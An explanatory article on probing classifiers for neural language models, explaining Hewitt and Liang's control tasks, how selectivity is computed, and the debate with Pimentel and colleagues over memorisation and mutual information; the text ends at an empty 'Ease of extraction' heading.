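# Control tasks and the selectivity of probes

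## Why a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out whether they carry some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy is hard to interpret because the vectors may already separate nouns from verbs, or the probe may have learned the distinction itself from its labelled training examples. To help distinguish these cases, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which every word has a fixed random label that the probe can only memorise. They defined a probe's selectivity as the difference between its accuracy on the original task and its accuracy on the control task.

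### Words, vectors and ELMo

Older language software used features that people had chosen, such as word classes, syntax trees, and labels for who did what to whom. Engineers could not always follow how a program combined these features, but they understood the features themselves. Large networks trained on raw text replaced these features with vectors, which are lists of unlabeled numbers. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) presents probing as an attempt to find out what the numbers contain. The vector that a network computes for a word at a given layer is the word's representation. The representation of the i-th word in a sentence is written h_i and consists of d numbers.

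A word token is one occurrence of a word in a text, and a word type is the distinct word form that its tokens share. Smith (2019), in *Contextual Word Representations*, illustrates the difference with the sentence "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text." It has thirteen tokens, counting the full stop, and eleven types, because "word" and lower-case "a" each occur twice.

Early word vectors belonged to types, so "love" had the same vector wherever it appeared. ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations*, computes a separate vector for each token from the whole sentence around it. It has three layers. The lowest turns the letters of a word into a vector and ignores the context. The two contextual layers above it, called ELMo1 and ELMo2, are LSTMs, a kind of network that reads a sentence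 one word at a time. Each has a forward half, trained to predict the next word, and a backward half, trained to predict the previous one. Each half produces 512 numbers per token, so the layer's combined vector has 1,024.

Hewitt and Liang ran the first control-task experiments on ELMo, a 2018 model long since replaced by transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They used a version trained on 5.5 billion words and did most of their work on ELMo1.

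### Two labelling tasks

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each token a grammatical category from a fixed list. Hewitt and Liang used 45 tags, with separate ones for singular and plural nouns, for instance. The word type alone does not always determine the tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "love is blind", where "love" is a noun. In "we love music" it is a verb, so a vector that supports correct tagging has to contain some information about the surrounding words.

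In dependency edge prediction, the probe predicts each word's head, the word on which it directly depends in the grammar of the sentence. In "greed can blind love", another sentence from Pimentel and colleagues, the main verb "blind" is the third word. "Greed" is its subject, "can" its auxiliary and "love" its object, so the correct answer for all three is position 3. "Blind" has no head within the sentence, and the evaluation skips it. Because the answers are positions, longer sentences have more possible answers. Hewitt and Liang scored each answer separately and did not require the answers to form a tree.

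The labels for both tasks come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that annotators marked with tags and phrase structure. Hewitt and Liang converted the phrase structure into dependencies. They trained their probes on 39,832 sentences and reported accuracy on the treebank's separate development set.

### What a probe computes

The simplest probe for tagging is linear. It predicts

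softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the vector of one token. The matrix A has 45 rows, one for each tag, and multiplying it by h gives 45 scores, to which b adds a constant each. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results.

A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, puts a further step in between. With one hidden layer, and with the constants left out, it predicts

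softmax(W2 ReLU(W1 h))

W1 maps the vector to a set of hidden units, ReLU sets every negative value to zero, and W2 maps the result to the 45 scores. Without the ReLU, the two matrices would multiply out into one, and the probe would be linear. The MLP also has many more adjustable numbers. On ELMo's vectors, the linear probe has about 46,000, while an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has more than a million.

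Finding a word's head requires comparing two words, so the counterpart of the linear probe for this task is bilinear. The bilinear probe pairs the word's vector with the vector of each word in the sentence and uses one matrix to compute a single score for each pair. A softmax over these scores gives the probability that each word is the head. An MLP can also score the pairs if it receives the two vectors joined end to end.

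All of these probes are trained the same way. Researchers run the annotated sentences through the language model and record the vectors. They keep the model's weights frozen, because changing them would alter the model being studied, and train only the probe's own matrices to make the correct labels more probable. The probe's accuracy is the percentage of tokens it labels correctly in sentences outside its training data.

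### What researchers infer from a high score

If a probe can predict parts of speech from ELMo's vectors, and does so better than it could from some cruder input, researchers usually infer that the vectors encode parts of speech. Peters and colleagues, for example, took success at tagging as a sign that ELMo's lower layer models aspects of syntax. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) surveyed the literature and found that researchers read good scores as evidence of a representation's quality, of the readability of the information in it, or of how easily one can extract that information, often without defining these terms. They read a low score as a sign that the property is missing or not present in a usable form. But a good score doesn't establish that the network uses the property in its own predictions. The probe is trained separately from the network and can pick up a correlation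 that the network doesn't use.

According to Hewitt, a probing experiment can test the claim that a representation has features that predict a property, and that a specific family of functions, such as linear functions, can extract them after training in a specific way on a specific dataset. The predictions must also generalize to held-out examples and beat those from a baseline representation. This claim is much narrower than "the network has learned parts of speech". The family of functions and the training data are part of the probe, so changing either can change the score even when the network stays the same. Belinkov asks whether an accuracy of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be determined from the number alone.

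### The lossless-encoding argument

Hewitt and Liang argue that if a representation is a lossless encoding, meaning that one could in principle recover the sentence from it, then a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it that a program could do from the text. Hewitt compares the representation to the output of a camera. One can train a network to recognise objects in photographs, but this doesn't show that the camera had learned to recognise them.

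Pimentel and colleagues prove a version of this in terms of mutual information. Let S be the sentence, R the vectors that a network computes from it, and T the label of one of its words, such as its part of speech. The mutual information I(T;S) is the amount by which knowing the sentence reduces uncertainty about the label. No computation on S can add information about T (the data-processing inequality), so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R). If no two sentences yield the same vectors, S is also a function of R, so the inequality holds in the other direction too and the two quantities are equal. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, regardless of what the network has learned.

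The assumption that vectors never coincide is mild, and there is now direct support for it in current models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in transformers that process text from left to right, two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token with probability one. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts in pairs, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested. From the vectors of one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early model, they reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. The proof does not cover ELMo, which is not a transformer. More importantly for probing, the result already holds for random weights, before any training. An untrained network therefore preserves its input too, so the presence of the information cannot be what distinguishes a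 trained network from an untrained one.

Researchers disagree about which probe to use. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy. They argue that probing estimates the mutual information between the representation and the structure, so one should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate. They are right about estimation, but they also prove that this mutual information is the same for the vectors as for the raw sentence, so even a perfect estimate would give us information only about English, not about ELMo. They accept this and suggest that future work should focus on ease of extraction, which they do not try to define.

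How easily a property can be extracted from a representation depends on the probe. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They found little agreement about how flexible a probe should be. Advocates of linear probes want to find information that is easy to extract, while advocates of MLPs reply that a network may encode a useful property non-linearly, which a linear probe would miss. Both have a point, so a probe needs to be flexible enough to find what the representation encodes, but not so flexible that it learns the task itself.

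### A toy language

The lossless argument concerns an ideal probe with unlimited data. Hewitt's blog post uses a toy language to show how an ordinary probe can also mislead, though less severely. The language has words a, b and so on, and linguists have sorted its tokens into three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A network trained on unlabeled text in this language outputs one of two symbols, M or N, for each token. Two symbols cannot distinguish three parts of speech, so the network has at best learned a coarser distinction.

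A version with just two words shows the mechanism. Suppose that these four cases are equally common:

| Word | Symbol from the network | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| a | M | Q |
| a | N | R |
| b | M | Q |
| b | N | S |

The network has learned to use context to separate Q from everything else, but it does not distinguish R from S. A probe that receives only the symbol will answer Q for M, and for N it can do no better than always choose R or always choose S. Its accuracy is 75 per cent, and all its errors confuse R with S, the distinction the network has not learned. A probe that receives only the word reaches 50 per cent.

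Real representations are vectors that can hold many kinds of information, very likely including the word's identity. A probe that receives both the symbol and the word can learn that N means R for the word a and S for the word b. Its accuracy then rises to 100 per cent, the same as on a network that had itself learned all three parts of speech. The probe now makes the distinction between R and S using a short list of words memorised from the labelled data, but we can't tell this from its accuracy. Hewitt calls this the probe confounder problem. It can arise even without a large MLP, because a linear probe can represent the rule by adding a score for the symbol to a score for the word.

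Testing a probe on held-out sentences does not show whether it has memorized each word's label. Most words in the test sentences also appear in the training data, so a memorized list of words and labels works as well on new sentences as on old ones. For English, Pimentel and colleagues measured the uncertainty about a token's tag at 3.61 bits, using a coarser scheme of 16 tags. A probe given only the word type reduced this to 0.64 bits, and a probe given contextual vectors from BERT, a transformer from 2018, reduced it to 0.23 bits. Word identity alone therefore provides most of the information needed to predict part of speech, so a probe that can recover word identities from the vectors needs little else from them to predict the tags.

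Many probing studies also train the same probe on a network whose contextual layers still have random weights. The difference between the two accuracies indicates how much the layers' training contributed. It does not measure the probe's own capacity, because the probe can memorise from either set of vectors, and neither accuracy shows how many correct answers come from memorisation. Measuring that requires labels that no network could have learned beforehand.

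## How a control task is built

A control task uses the same sentences, vectors and possible answers as a real labelling task, but it assigns each word's correct answer at random. Hewitt and Liang call the real task the linguistic task and build a separate control for each one. In the control for part-of-speech tagging, the possible answers are still the 45 tags, but "love" might count as a preposition and "music" as a past-tense verb wherever they occur.

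### Structure and randomness

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure and randomness. Structure means that the correct output for a token depends only on its word type. Randomness means that the output for each word type is drawn at random, independently of the others. Hewitt explains in *Designing and Interpreting Probes* that no representation can have learned the task beforehand, because the labels are random, but a probe can still learn it, because each word keeps its label.

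Without structure, each token would get its own random tag, so "love" might be tagged as a preposition in one sentence and a number in the next. Nothing a probe learned from the training sentences would help it tag new ones, so its accuracy on them would stay at chance, whether it was a linear probe or an MLP with a million parameters.

Without randomness, the labels could match something the network has already learned. If we gave every word type its most common part of speech, the task would have structure, but a probe could solve it easily from vectors that encode parts of speech. A high score would then have the same two explanations as before. We also have to draw each word type's label independently. If we only shuffled the names of the tags, so that all nouns became "preposition" and all verbs became "number", the labels would look random, but a probe could solve the task with whatever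 already separates nouns from verbs. With independent draws, the label of "music" doesn't help predict the label of "greed", so the probe has to learn each word separately.

Because the labels are assigned to words at random, the vectors don't encode them, but they can still encode which word they belong to. To answer correctly, a probe has to identify the word from its vector and then produce that word's label. The first step depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2 with a control task for tagging. An MLP probe reached 69.6 per cent accuracy on the control labels with the trained model's vectors, but only 45.7 per cent with vectors from a copy of the model with random weights. A linear probe dropped from 48.8 to 35.8 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that control accuracy can't be attributed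 to the probe alone. This qualifies Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe itself can learn a control task. The probe does have to learn which label belongs to which word, but this is easier with some vectors than with others.

### Relabelling a text

The control for tagging starts with the vocabulary V, the set of all word types in the corpus. For each type v, one draws a control behaviour C(v), which fixes the output for all tokens of that type. In tagging, C(v) is a tag. This tag replaces the real tag of every token of type v in the training and evaluation texts, so a sentence with the words x_1, ..., x_T gets the labels C(x_1), ..., C(x_T).

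The sentences do not change, so the control task can reuse the vectors recorded for the linguistic task. The last step is to train a new probe on the control labels, using the same kind of probe and the same settings but fresh starting weights. Its accuracy on the evaluation text is the control accuracy needed to calculate selectivity.

The sentences "love is blind", "we love music" and "greed can blind love" form an example corpus with ten tokens and seven types. The table shows one possible draw of control labels.

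| Word type | Real part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| love | noun, verb, noun | preposition |
| is | verb | singular noun |
| blind | adjective, verb | number |
| we | pronoun | determiner |
| music | noun | past-tense verb |
| greed | noun | singular noun |
| can | auxiliary verb | adjective |

"Love" is a noun in two of the sentences and a verb in the other, but its control label is "preposition" in all three. "Blind" changes from an adjective to a verb in the real task, but its control label stays "number". The control label for "greed" matches its real tag by chance, which will happen with a few words in any large vocabulary.

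If the first two sentences are the training text and the third is the evaluation text, a probe can label "blind" and "love" correctly in the control task by memorising their labels. It can only guess the labels of "greed" and "can", which it has never seen. In the linguistic task, a probe that had memorised "blind" as an adjective would get it wrong in the third sentence, but one that could recognise a noun from its vector might label "greed" correctly without having seen the word.

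NeuroX, a software package for analysing neural networks, includes a function that does the relabelling. It goes through the training text first, then the development and test texts, drawing a label the first time each word appears and reusing it from then on. Separate draws for the training and test texts would destroy the structure, because "love" could have one label in training and another in testing, and memorising the first would not help in testing.

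The designer of a control task also has to decide whether capitalised and lowercase forms count as the same word. By default, NeuroX treats "Love" and "love" as two types with separate labels, though users can turn this off. Separate labels give the probe more to memorise, and more of the evaluation words will be new to it. Hewitt and Liang used the treebank without preprocessing, so capitalised forms presumably counted as separate types in their experiments.

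The same method can be used for languages other than English. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a control task for MasakhaPOS, a tagging dataset for African languages. The control assigns a random tag to each distinct word in the dataset.

### How to draw the tags

Hewitt and Liang drew control labels from the distribution of the 45 tags among the tokens of the real task, so a tag that covers more real tokens is more likely to become a control label. They wanted each label's overall share to be similar in the two tasks, but added that the exact distribution isn't crucial. NeuroX uses this method by default and also offers uniform drawing, where every tag is equally likely.

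The share of each label matters because a probe that has learned nothing about individual words can still get some answers right by always giving the most common label. If that label is much more common in the real task than in the control, part of the difference between the two accuracies comes from guessing and not from memorisation.

Neither method guarantees a particular balance, because we draw tags for word types but measure their shares over tokens. Suppose "the" makes up 5 per cent of all tokens and we draw uniformly from 45 tags. Each tag should cover about 2.2 per cent of tokens on average. But the tag drawn for "the" gets 5 per cent from that word alone, plus an expected 2.1 per cent or so from the other words, for a total of around 7 per cent. Drawing from the real distribution has the same problem. If "the" draws a tag that covers 0.1 per cent of tokens in the real task, that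 tag covers at least 5 per cent in the control task.

The labels in Li and colleagues' control task were unevenly distributed. They assigned each distinct word a random label from a set of 48, so an even spread would have given each label 2.08 per cent of the tokens. Always answering with the most common label scored 6.58 per cent on the control task, compared with 12.58 per cent on the real task.

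The size of the effect follows from the frequencies of the words. If each type v makes up a fraction p(v) of the tokens and draws a given tag with probability q, the tag's expected share is q. Because the draws are independent, the standard deviation of the share is

√( q(1 − q) · Σ p(v)² )

where the sum runs over all types. Squaring makes rare words almost irrelevant, even if there are thousands of them, so nearly all the variation comes from a few very frequent words. With the same illustrative 5 per cent for "the" and a tag with q = 0.13, this one word contributes a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. Repeating the whole procedure with several independent draws shows how much a result depends on such accidents.

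### The control for dependency edges

In dependency edge prediction the answer is a position in the sentence, so C(v) has to be a rule that gives a valid position in a sentence of any length T, rather than a fixed position. If "love" drew position 7, its label would not exist in the three-word sentence "love is blind". If we drew only from positions that every sentence has, the control would never use most of the positions available in longer sentences.

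Hewitt and Liang used three rules and drew one for each word type, with equal probability:

- attach to self: the answer for a token at position i is i
- attach to first: the answer is 1
- attach to last: the answer is T

Each word keeps the same rule in every sentence, but the word it points to depends on the sentence. If "love" is randomly assigned "attach to first", it points to position 1 in all three example sentences, which is "love" itself in "love is blind", "we" in "we love music" and "greed" in "greed can blind love". If "greed" is assigned "attach to last", it points to "love" at position 4 in the third sentence, and it would point to position 20 in a twenty-word sentence.

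These arrows do not form a grammatical tree, since two words can point at each other and a word can point at itself. The linguistic task doesn't require a tree either, so both tasks have the same possible answers, and the lack of a tree doesn't disqualify the control.

Unlike the tagging control, the dependency control requires a probe to recognise word positions as well as memorise rules. The probe receives pairs of vectors without position numbers, so it has to tell from the vectors which word is first, which is last and which is the word itself. Its control accuracy thus reflects some information about position as well as its capacity to memorise. There are only three rules, so a random guess is right about a third of the time, and slightly more often at the edges of a sentence, where two rules give the same answer.

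### The highest possible control accuracy

Even a perfect memoriser can't reach 100 per cent on a control task if the evaluation text contains new words. Pimentel and colleagues describe the best solution for the tagging control task, a lookup table with no learned parameters. If a word occurred in the training text, the table returns the label it had there. Otherwise it returns the most frequent label in the training text.

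Let u be the out-of-vocabulary rate, the share of evaluation tokens whose type never occurs in the training text. The table is always right on the remaining 1 − u, because a word's control label never changes. Let e be the error rate of guessing on the new words. The table is right on a share u(1 − e) of all tokens by luck, so its total accuracy is

(1 − u) + u(1 − e) = 1 − ue

A probe's expected accuracy on the control task can't exceed 1 − ue, however good the representation. The vector of a new word may be similar to that of a word seen in training, but this doesn't help the probe, because the control task assigns the two words' labels independently. In the linguistic task the similarity often does help, since similar words tend to have similar tags, so the ceiling doesn't apply there.

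The next table gives this ceiling for some invented out-of-vocabulary rates. We assume that the most common tag has a probability of 13 per cent under the real distribution, and we ignore the small advantage of guessing at the edges of a sentence in the dependency task.

| Out-of-vocabulary rate (illustrative) | 45 tags, real distribution | 45 tags, uniform | Three dependency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
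| 3% | 97.4% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| 100% | 13.0% | 2.2% | 33.3% |

When a text has few new words, the choice between the real and the uniform distribution changes the ceiling on control accuracy by only 0.3 points, which fits Hewitt and Liang's remark that the exact distribution isn't crucial. The ceiling varies much more with the share of new words. A control accuracy of 80 per cent would be close to perfect memorisation on a text with 20 per cent new words, but far from it on a text with 3 per cent.

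Pimentel and colleagues calculate e from the whole test set, as the share of tokens that don't have the most frequent label. Calculating it from only the new words is safer. When labels are drawn uniformly, the most frequent label may be the most frequent only because it was assigned to "the". "The" is never a new word, so guessing that label for new words is right only one time in 45.

When none of the test words appear in the training text, memorised labels are useless and the control task can't distinguish one probe from another. Some researchers create this situation on purpose in the linguistic task. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) notes that, with vectors that ignore context, splitting the vocabulary so that the probe is trained on one set of words and tested on another avoids the problem of memorisation. But the paper argues for evaluating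 on the full test set and measuring how much the probe memorises. A control task has the same aim, and it needs words that occur in both the training and test texts.

### Random labels by word and by example

Computer scientists had already used random labels to study neural networks, but they randomised each example separately. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR10, a collection of images in ten classes, after replacing every image's class with a random one. The labels stayed fixed during training, so a network could memorise them over repeated passes through the images. One network, a version of the image-recognition model Inception, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training labels. It scored 9.78 per cent on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The same network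 scored 85.75 per cent on the test images when trained on the true labels.

Even with a million images from a thousand classes, a larger version of the network matched 95.2 per cent of the random training labels. This mattered for learning theory because it showed that networks that do well on real data can also memorise noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a 2026 paper, still cites this result as evidence that deep networks do not form a simple class of models.

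Applied to tagging, this method would give every token its own random tag. A probe could memorise the tags in the training text, but this would not help it tag new sentences, because the next occurrence of "love" would get a new random tag. Memorisation would therefore show up only in accuracy on the training text. Researchers measure accuracy on the linguistic task with held-out sentences, so the two accuracies would not be comparable.

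Training accuracy is also a poor way to tell large probes apart. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. Any probe large enough for its training text can therefore, in principle, reach 100 per cent training accuracy, whether or not it can recognise a word in a new sentence.

When labels are drawn by example, the probe has to memorise a separate answer for each vector, whereas labels drawn by type require it to find what all the vectors of "love" have in common and attach one answer to that. In a text with 100,000 tokens and 10,000 types, for example, drawing by type reduces the number of labels to learn from 100,000 to 10,000. A probe that learns these labels can apply them to new sentences, just as a probe in the linguistic task can apply a memorised list of words and their usual tags. Labels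 drawn by type therefore suit a test of whether probes memorise words, although some later studies shuffle by example because their labels are not assigned to words.

### The objection that control tasks are too simple

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controlled baselines but object to both of Hewitt and Liang's requirements, structure and randomness. Structure removes ambiguity, because the control task can label "love" as a noun or a verb but never both. They argue that the two requirements together may produce a relatively trivial task that doesn't look like natural language. They point to the lookup table as evidence, since a task that needs no learned parameters can hardly require any knowledge of language.

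A control task is meant to measure how well a probe can memorise labels for words, so it's suitable for memorisation to be the best strategy, even though the task doesn't resemble language in this respect. If the control labels depended on context in some natural way, a representation that encodes context might help the probe, and the score would no longer isolate memorisation. The lookup table from words to labels also provides a known maximum against which to compare a control accuracy.

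The task is also harder for a probe than for the table, because the probe has to recover the word from a vector, while the table receives the word itself. The linear probe that Li and colleagues trained on GPT-2 got fewer than half of the control labels right.

For English tagging, the loss of ambiguity is fairly small, since Pimentel and colleagues estimate that ambiguity accounts for at most about 18 per cent of the uncertainty about a token's tag. For the rest, a lookup table is a realistic model of what a probe might do in the linguistic task. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise a probe for memorising, given that people who know a language have memorised its words. This is an argument against rejecting a probe because it memorises well, but it is still useful to measure how well the probe memorises.

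The objection is stronger against the claim that a control task captures everything a probe could add by itself. In Hewitt's toy language, the probe succeeded by combining the word with the network's symbol. A control task gives each word one label regardless of the symbol, so it doesn't test whether the probe can memorise such combinations. Drawing a random label for each pair of neighbouring words would restore the ambiguity, since "love" could have one label after "we" and another after "blind". But many pairs in the evaluation text would never have occurred in training, so the highest accuracy a probe could be expected to reach would be much lower.

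## How selectivity is computed and what it measures

Selectivity compares the results of one kind of probe on two tasks that use the same vectors:

selectivity = linguistic task accuracy − control accuracy

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of held-out tokens correctly from ELMo1 vectors. On the control task, the same kind of probe assigned the correct random label to 71.2 per cent of them. The linear probe's selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points.

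### The procedure

Computing selectivity takes six steps:

1. Run the annotated sentences through the network and record the representation of each token. Both tasks use these vectors.
2. Choose a kind of probe and fix its settings, such as the number of hidden units, the amount of dropout and the rule for ending training.
3. Train a probe with these settings on the real labels and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.
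4. Draw the control labels, train a new probe on them with the same settings, and measure its accuracy on the same held-out sentences.
5. Subtract the control accuracy from the linguistic task accuracy.
6. Repeat with other label draws and other starting weights, and average the results.

Only the labels change, so the difference in accuracy has to come from the labels. If we tuned the two probes separately and ended up with 10 hidden units for tagging and 1,000 for the control task, part of the difference would come from the probes' sizes. The control task also needs a new probe, because one that had already learned the real tags would start from weights fitted to those tags.

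The two probes need the same stopping rule, but not the same number of training steps. Hewitt and Liang halved the learning rate after every pass through the training text that failed to reach a new lowest loss on the development set. They stopped after four such passes in a row, or after 100,000 steps at the latest. A probe that was slow to memorise random labels could therefore train for longer. With a short fixed limit, its training might end before it had memorised as many labels as it could.

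Hewitt's post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* defines selectivity for a given probe family and representation. The figure of 26.0 is therefore for linear probes on ELMo1, and it may differ for another probe or layer.

The result of a single run depends on which labels the words were randomly assigned and on the probes' starting weights. Hewitt and Liang's results give a rough idea of the variation. They report the bilinear probe with default settings on ELMo1 twice, presumably from separate runs, with accuracies of 89.0 and 89.7 per cent and selectivities of 6.6 and 6.7 points. A difference of a few tenths of a point is therefore weak evidence that two probes differ.

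Later studies repeat the training more systematically. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used three random seeds for the real task and three for the control, and took the difference between the averages. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, averaged its control results over ten random shuffles of the labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also used ten shuffles, across three model seeds. Changing only the starting weights is not enough, because if "the" is randomly assigned a very common label, it keeps that label in every run until the labels are reassigned.

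### Software that reports selectivity

*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021) presents Probe-Ably, a program that automates most of this work. The user supplies vectors and labels. Probe-Ably trains linear and MLP probes of varying complexity on the real and control labels, then plots accuracy and selectivity against complexity. It measures an MLP's complexity by the number of parameters and a linear probe's by the nuclear norm, the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which approximates the matrix's rank.

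Testing 50 settings of one kind of probe on each of twelve layers requires 600 probes for one task, and the control task doubles this to 1,200. Ferreira and colleagues advise users to watch for when selectivity starts to fall as the probe becomes more complex. Beyond that point, the probe is flexible enough to fit random labels, so its accuracy on the real task is less trustworthy.

Probe-Ably assigns random control labels to the examples unless the user supplies a file of control labels. When each example is a token, the same word can then get different labels in different places. Control accuracy therefore stays near chance for every probe, and selectivity no longer reflects memorisation. Ferreira and colleagues loaded Hewitt and Liang's control task instead for their own demonstration, which tagged the Penn Treebank from the layers of BERT.

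*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also keeps the original word-level design and calculates selectivity for each layer of recent language models.

### What moves the number

Both accuracies are averaged over tokens, so a word that occurs a thousand times has a thousand times the weight of a word that occurs once. A probe can therefore reach a high control accuracy by memorising a few frequent words.

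Suppose a text has 10,000 word types, and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common. This pattern, called Zipf's law, roughly fits natural text. Suppose also that a probe memorises the most common words first and guesses the others correctly 13 per cent of the time.

| Word types memorised | Share of all tokens | Control accuracy |
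|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 39% |
| 100 | 53% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

On this text, a probe could reach a control accuracy of 71.2 per cent by memorising about 390 words, or 4 per cent of the vocabulary. Real probes won't memorise words in such a neat order, but the example shows that control accuracy isn't the share of the vocabulary a probe has learned.

Chance and new words also limit the range of selectivity. Guessing gets about 13 per cent of the tagging control and a third of the dependency control right. With a linguistic task accuracy of 97.2 per cent, selectivity could therefore reach about 84 points for tagging but only about 64 for dependencies. Using the ceilings calculated earlier for tagging, a perfect memoriser would have a selectivity of −0.2 points if 3 per cent of the evaluation tokens were new and 14.6 points if 20 per cent were new, so a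 selectivity of 15 can mean quite different things on two texts.

Some researchers rescale the difference, which can make the same result look much weaker or stronger. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) divides it by the control accuracy and gives values above 0.5 as an example of a model using genuine linguistic patterns. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe would score 26.0 / 71.2 = 0.37, which is below 0.5. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* uses the plain difference for classification, but for predicting numbers it reports the proportion by which the error falls from the control task to the real one. By that measure, the linear probe would score 0.90 out of a possible 1, because its error rate falls from 28.8 to 2.8 per cent.

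For tasks with numerical answers, Wang and colleagues subtract the R² on the control task from the R² on the real task, where R² is the share of the variation that a probe explains. On held-out data, R² is negative when the probe's predictions are worse than always giving the average. If the control score is negative, selectivity is higher than the score on the real task, which can't happen with accuracies.

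### Two separate probes

The control accuracy measures how well a probe of this kind can memorise random labels. It comes from a different probe than the tagging accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the tagging probe memorised. The subtraction therefore doesn't split the linear probe's tagging accuracy into 71.2 points from memorisation and 26.0 from the representation. Wang and colleagues come close to treating it as such a split when they write that selectivity discounts the part of the score that memorisation can provide.

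The tagging probe may have memorised less, because it did not need to memorise words whose tags it could read from their vectors. But 71.2 per cent may also understate how much memorisation helped it. Words with similar vectors often share a tag, so the probe can store one answer for a whole group, whereas with random labels it has to separate the members of the group.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives a stronger reading, in which high selectivity indicates that the probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the property. This doesn't follow if the probe can learn a general rule from its own training data. Suppose a network's vectors record how words are spelled but not their parts of speech. A probe could learn from the labelled sentences that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs, and the rule would also work on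 new words. The rule wouldn't help on the control task, where "quickly" and "slowly" have unrelated labels. Selectivity would therefore be high, even though the probe had learned the connection between spelling and part of speech from the labelled sentences.

### When selectivity is negative

Selectivity is negative when a probe does better on random labels than on real ones, which can easily happen when the probe only memorises words.

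The lookup table described earlier can serve as an example of a probe. If a word had several tags in the training text, the table returns the most frequent one. We test it on a made-up sample of 1,000 tokens. Of these, 250 are words such as "love" that can have two tags, and the usual tag is correct for 70 per cent of them. Another 100 are words that were not in the training text. The most common real tag, singular noun, is correct for 30 of these, and the most common control label is correct for 13.

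| Evaluation tokens | Number | Correct real tags | Correct control labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known words with one tag | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| Known words with two tags | 250 | 175 | 250 |
| New words | 100 | 30 | 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | 855 | 913 |

The selectivity is 85.5 − 91.3 = −5.8 points. The lookup table gets 75 tokens wrong on the real task because it ignores context, while the control task doesn't require context. On the new words, it gets only 17 more tokens right on the real task than on the control task.

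A negative value therefore means that knowing the word helped more on the control task than on the real one, and that the probe didn't get enough other information from the vectors to make up the difference. It doesn't mean that the vectors lack the property or that the probe failed on the real task, where the lookup table still got 85.5 per cent right. Hewitt and Liang measured slightly negative values for dependency edges, where the right answer depends heavily on the rest of the sentence.

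Zero is not a natural dividing line either. If more than about a third of the tokens were new, with everything else in proportion, this lookup table would have positive selectivity without having learned anything more.

A probe that is good at memorising can also have low selectivity on an excellent representation. Suppose a probe memorises as well as the lookup table but can also use context, and gets 240 of the ambiguous tokens and 80 of the new ones right. Its accuracy on the real task rises to 97.0 per cent, but its selectivity is only 5.7 points. The low selectivity here reflects the probe's ability to memorise, and we would need a more restricted probe to learn much about the vectors.

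### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a probe's ability to memorise should count against it, because they treat probing as an estimate of mutual information. We can't calculate I(T;R), the information that a vector R carries about a label T, directly, because we don't know the true probability of each label given each vector. A probe gives a lower bound:

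I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − L

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before we see the vector, and L is the probe's cross-entropy loss. To calculate L, we take the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to each token's correct label, and average over the tokens.

For English tags and BERT, the figures given earlier were 3.61 bits for H(T) and 0.23 for L, so the vectors provide at least about 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 would give a bound of only 3.11 bits. Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained 50 probes with different settings for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. They did not limit the probes' ability to memorise.

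Selectivity is of no use in choosing a probe when the goal is to find out whether the vectors contain enough information to predict the tags. Any probe that predicts the tags from the vectors shows that they do, whether it learned the task or found the answer in the vectors.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. But this argument doesn't distinguish what the network has memorised from what the probe has memorised. If a network has learned from raw text that "greed" behaves like a noun, its vector for "greed" may resemble those of other nouns. A simple probe can then classify it as a noun without memorising the word, so selectivity doesn't fall.

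Hewitt and Liang's warning against maximising selectivity still applies. A hypothetical probe that gets 90 per cent on the real task and 50 per cent on the control would have a selectivity of 40 points, compared with 26 for their linear probe, but it would miss many tags that the linear probe can recover. Hewitt and Liang ask for both high linguistic task accuracy and high selectivity, though they give no rule for weighing one against the other.

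### Ease of extraction

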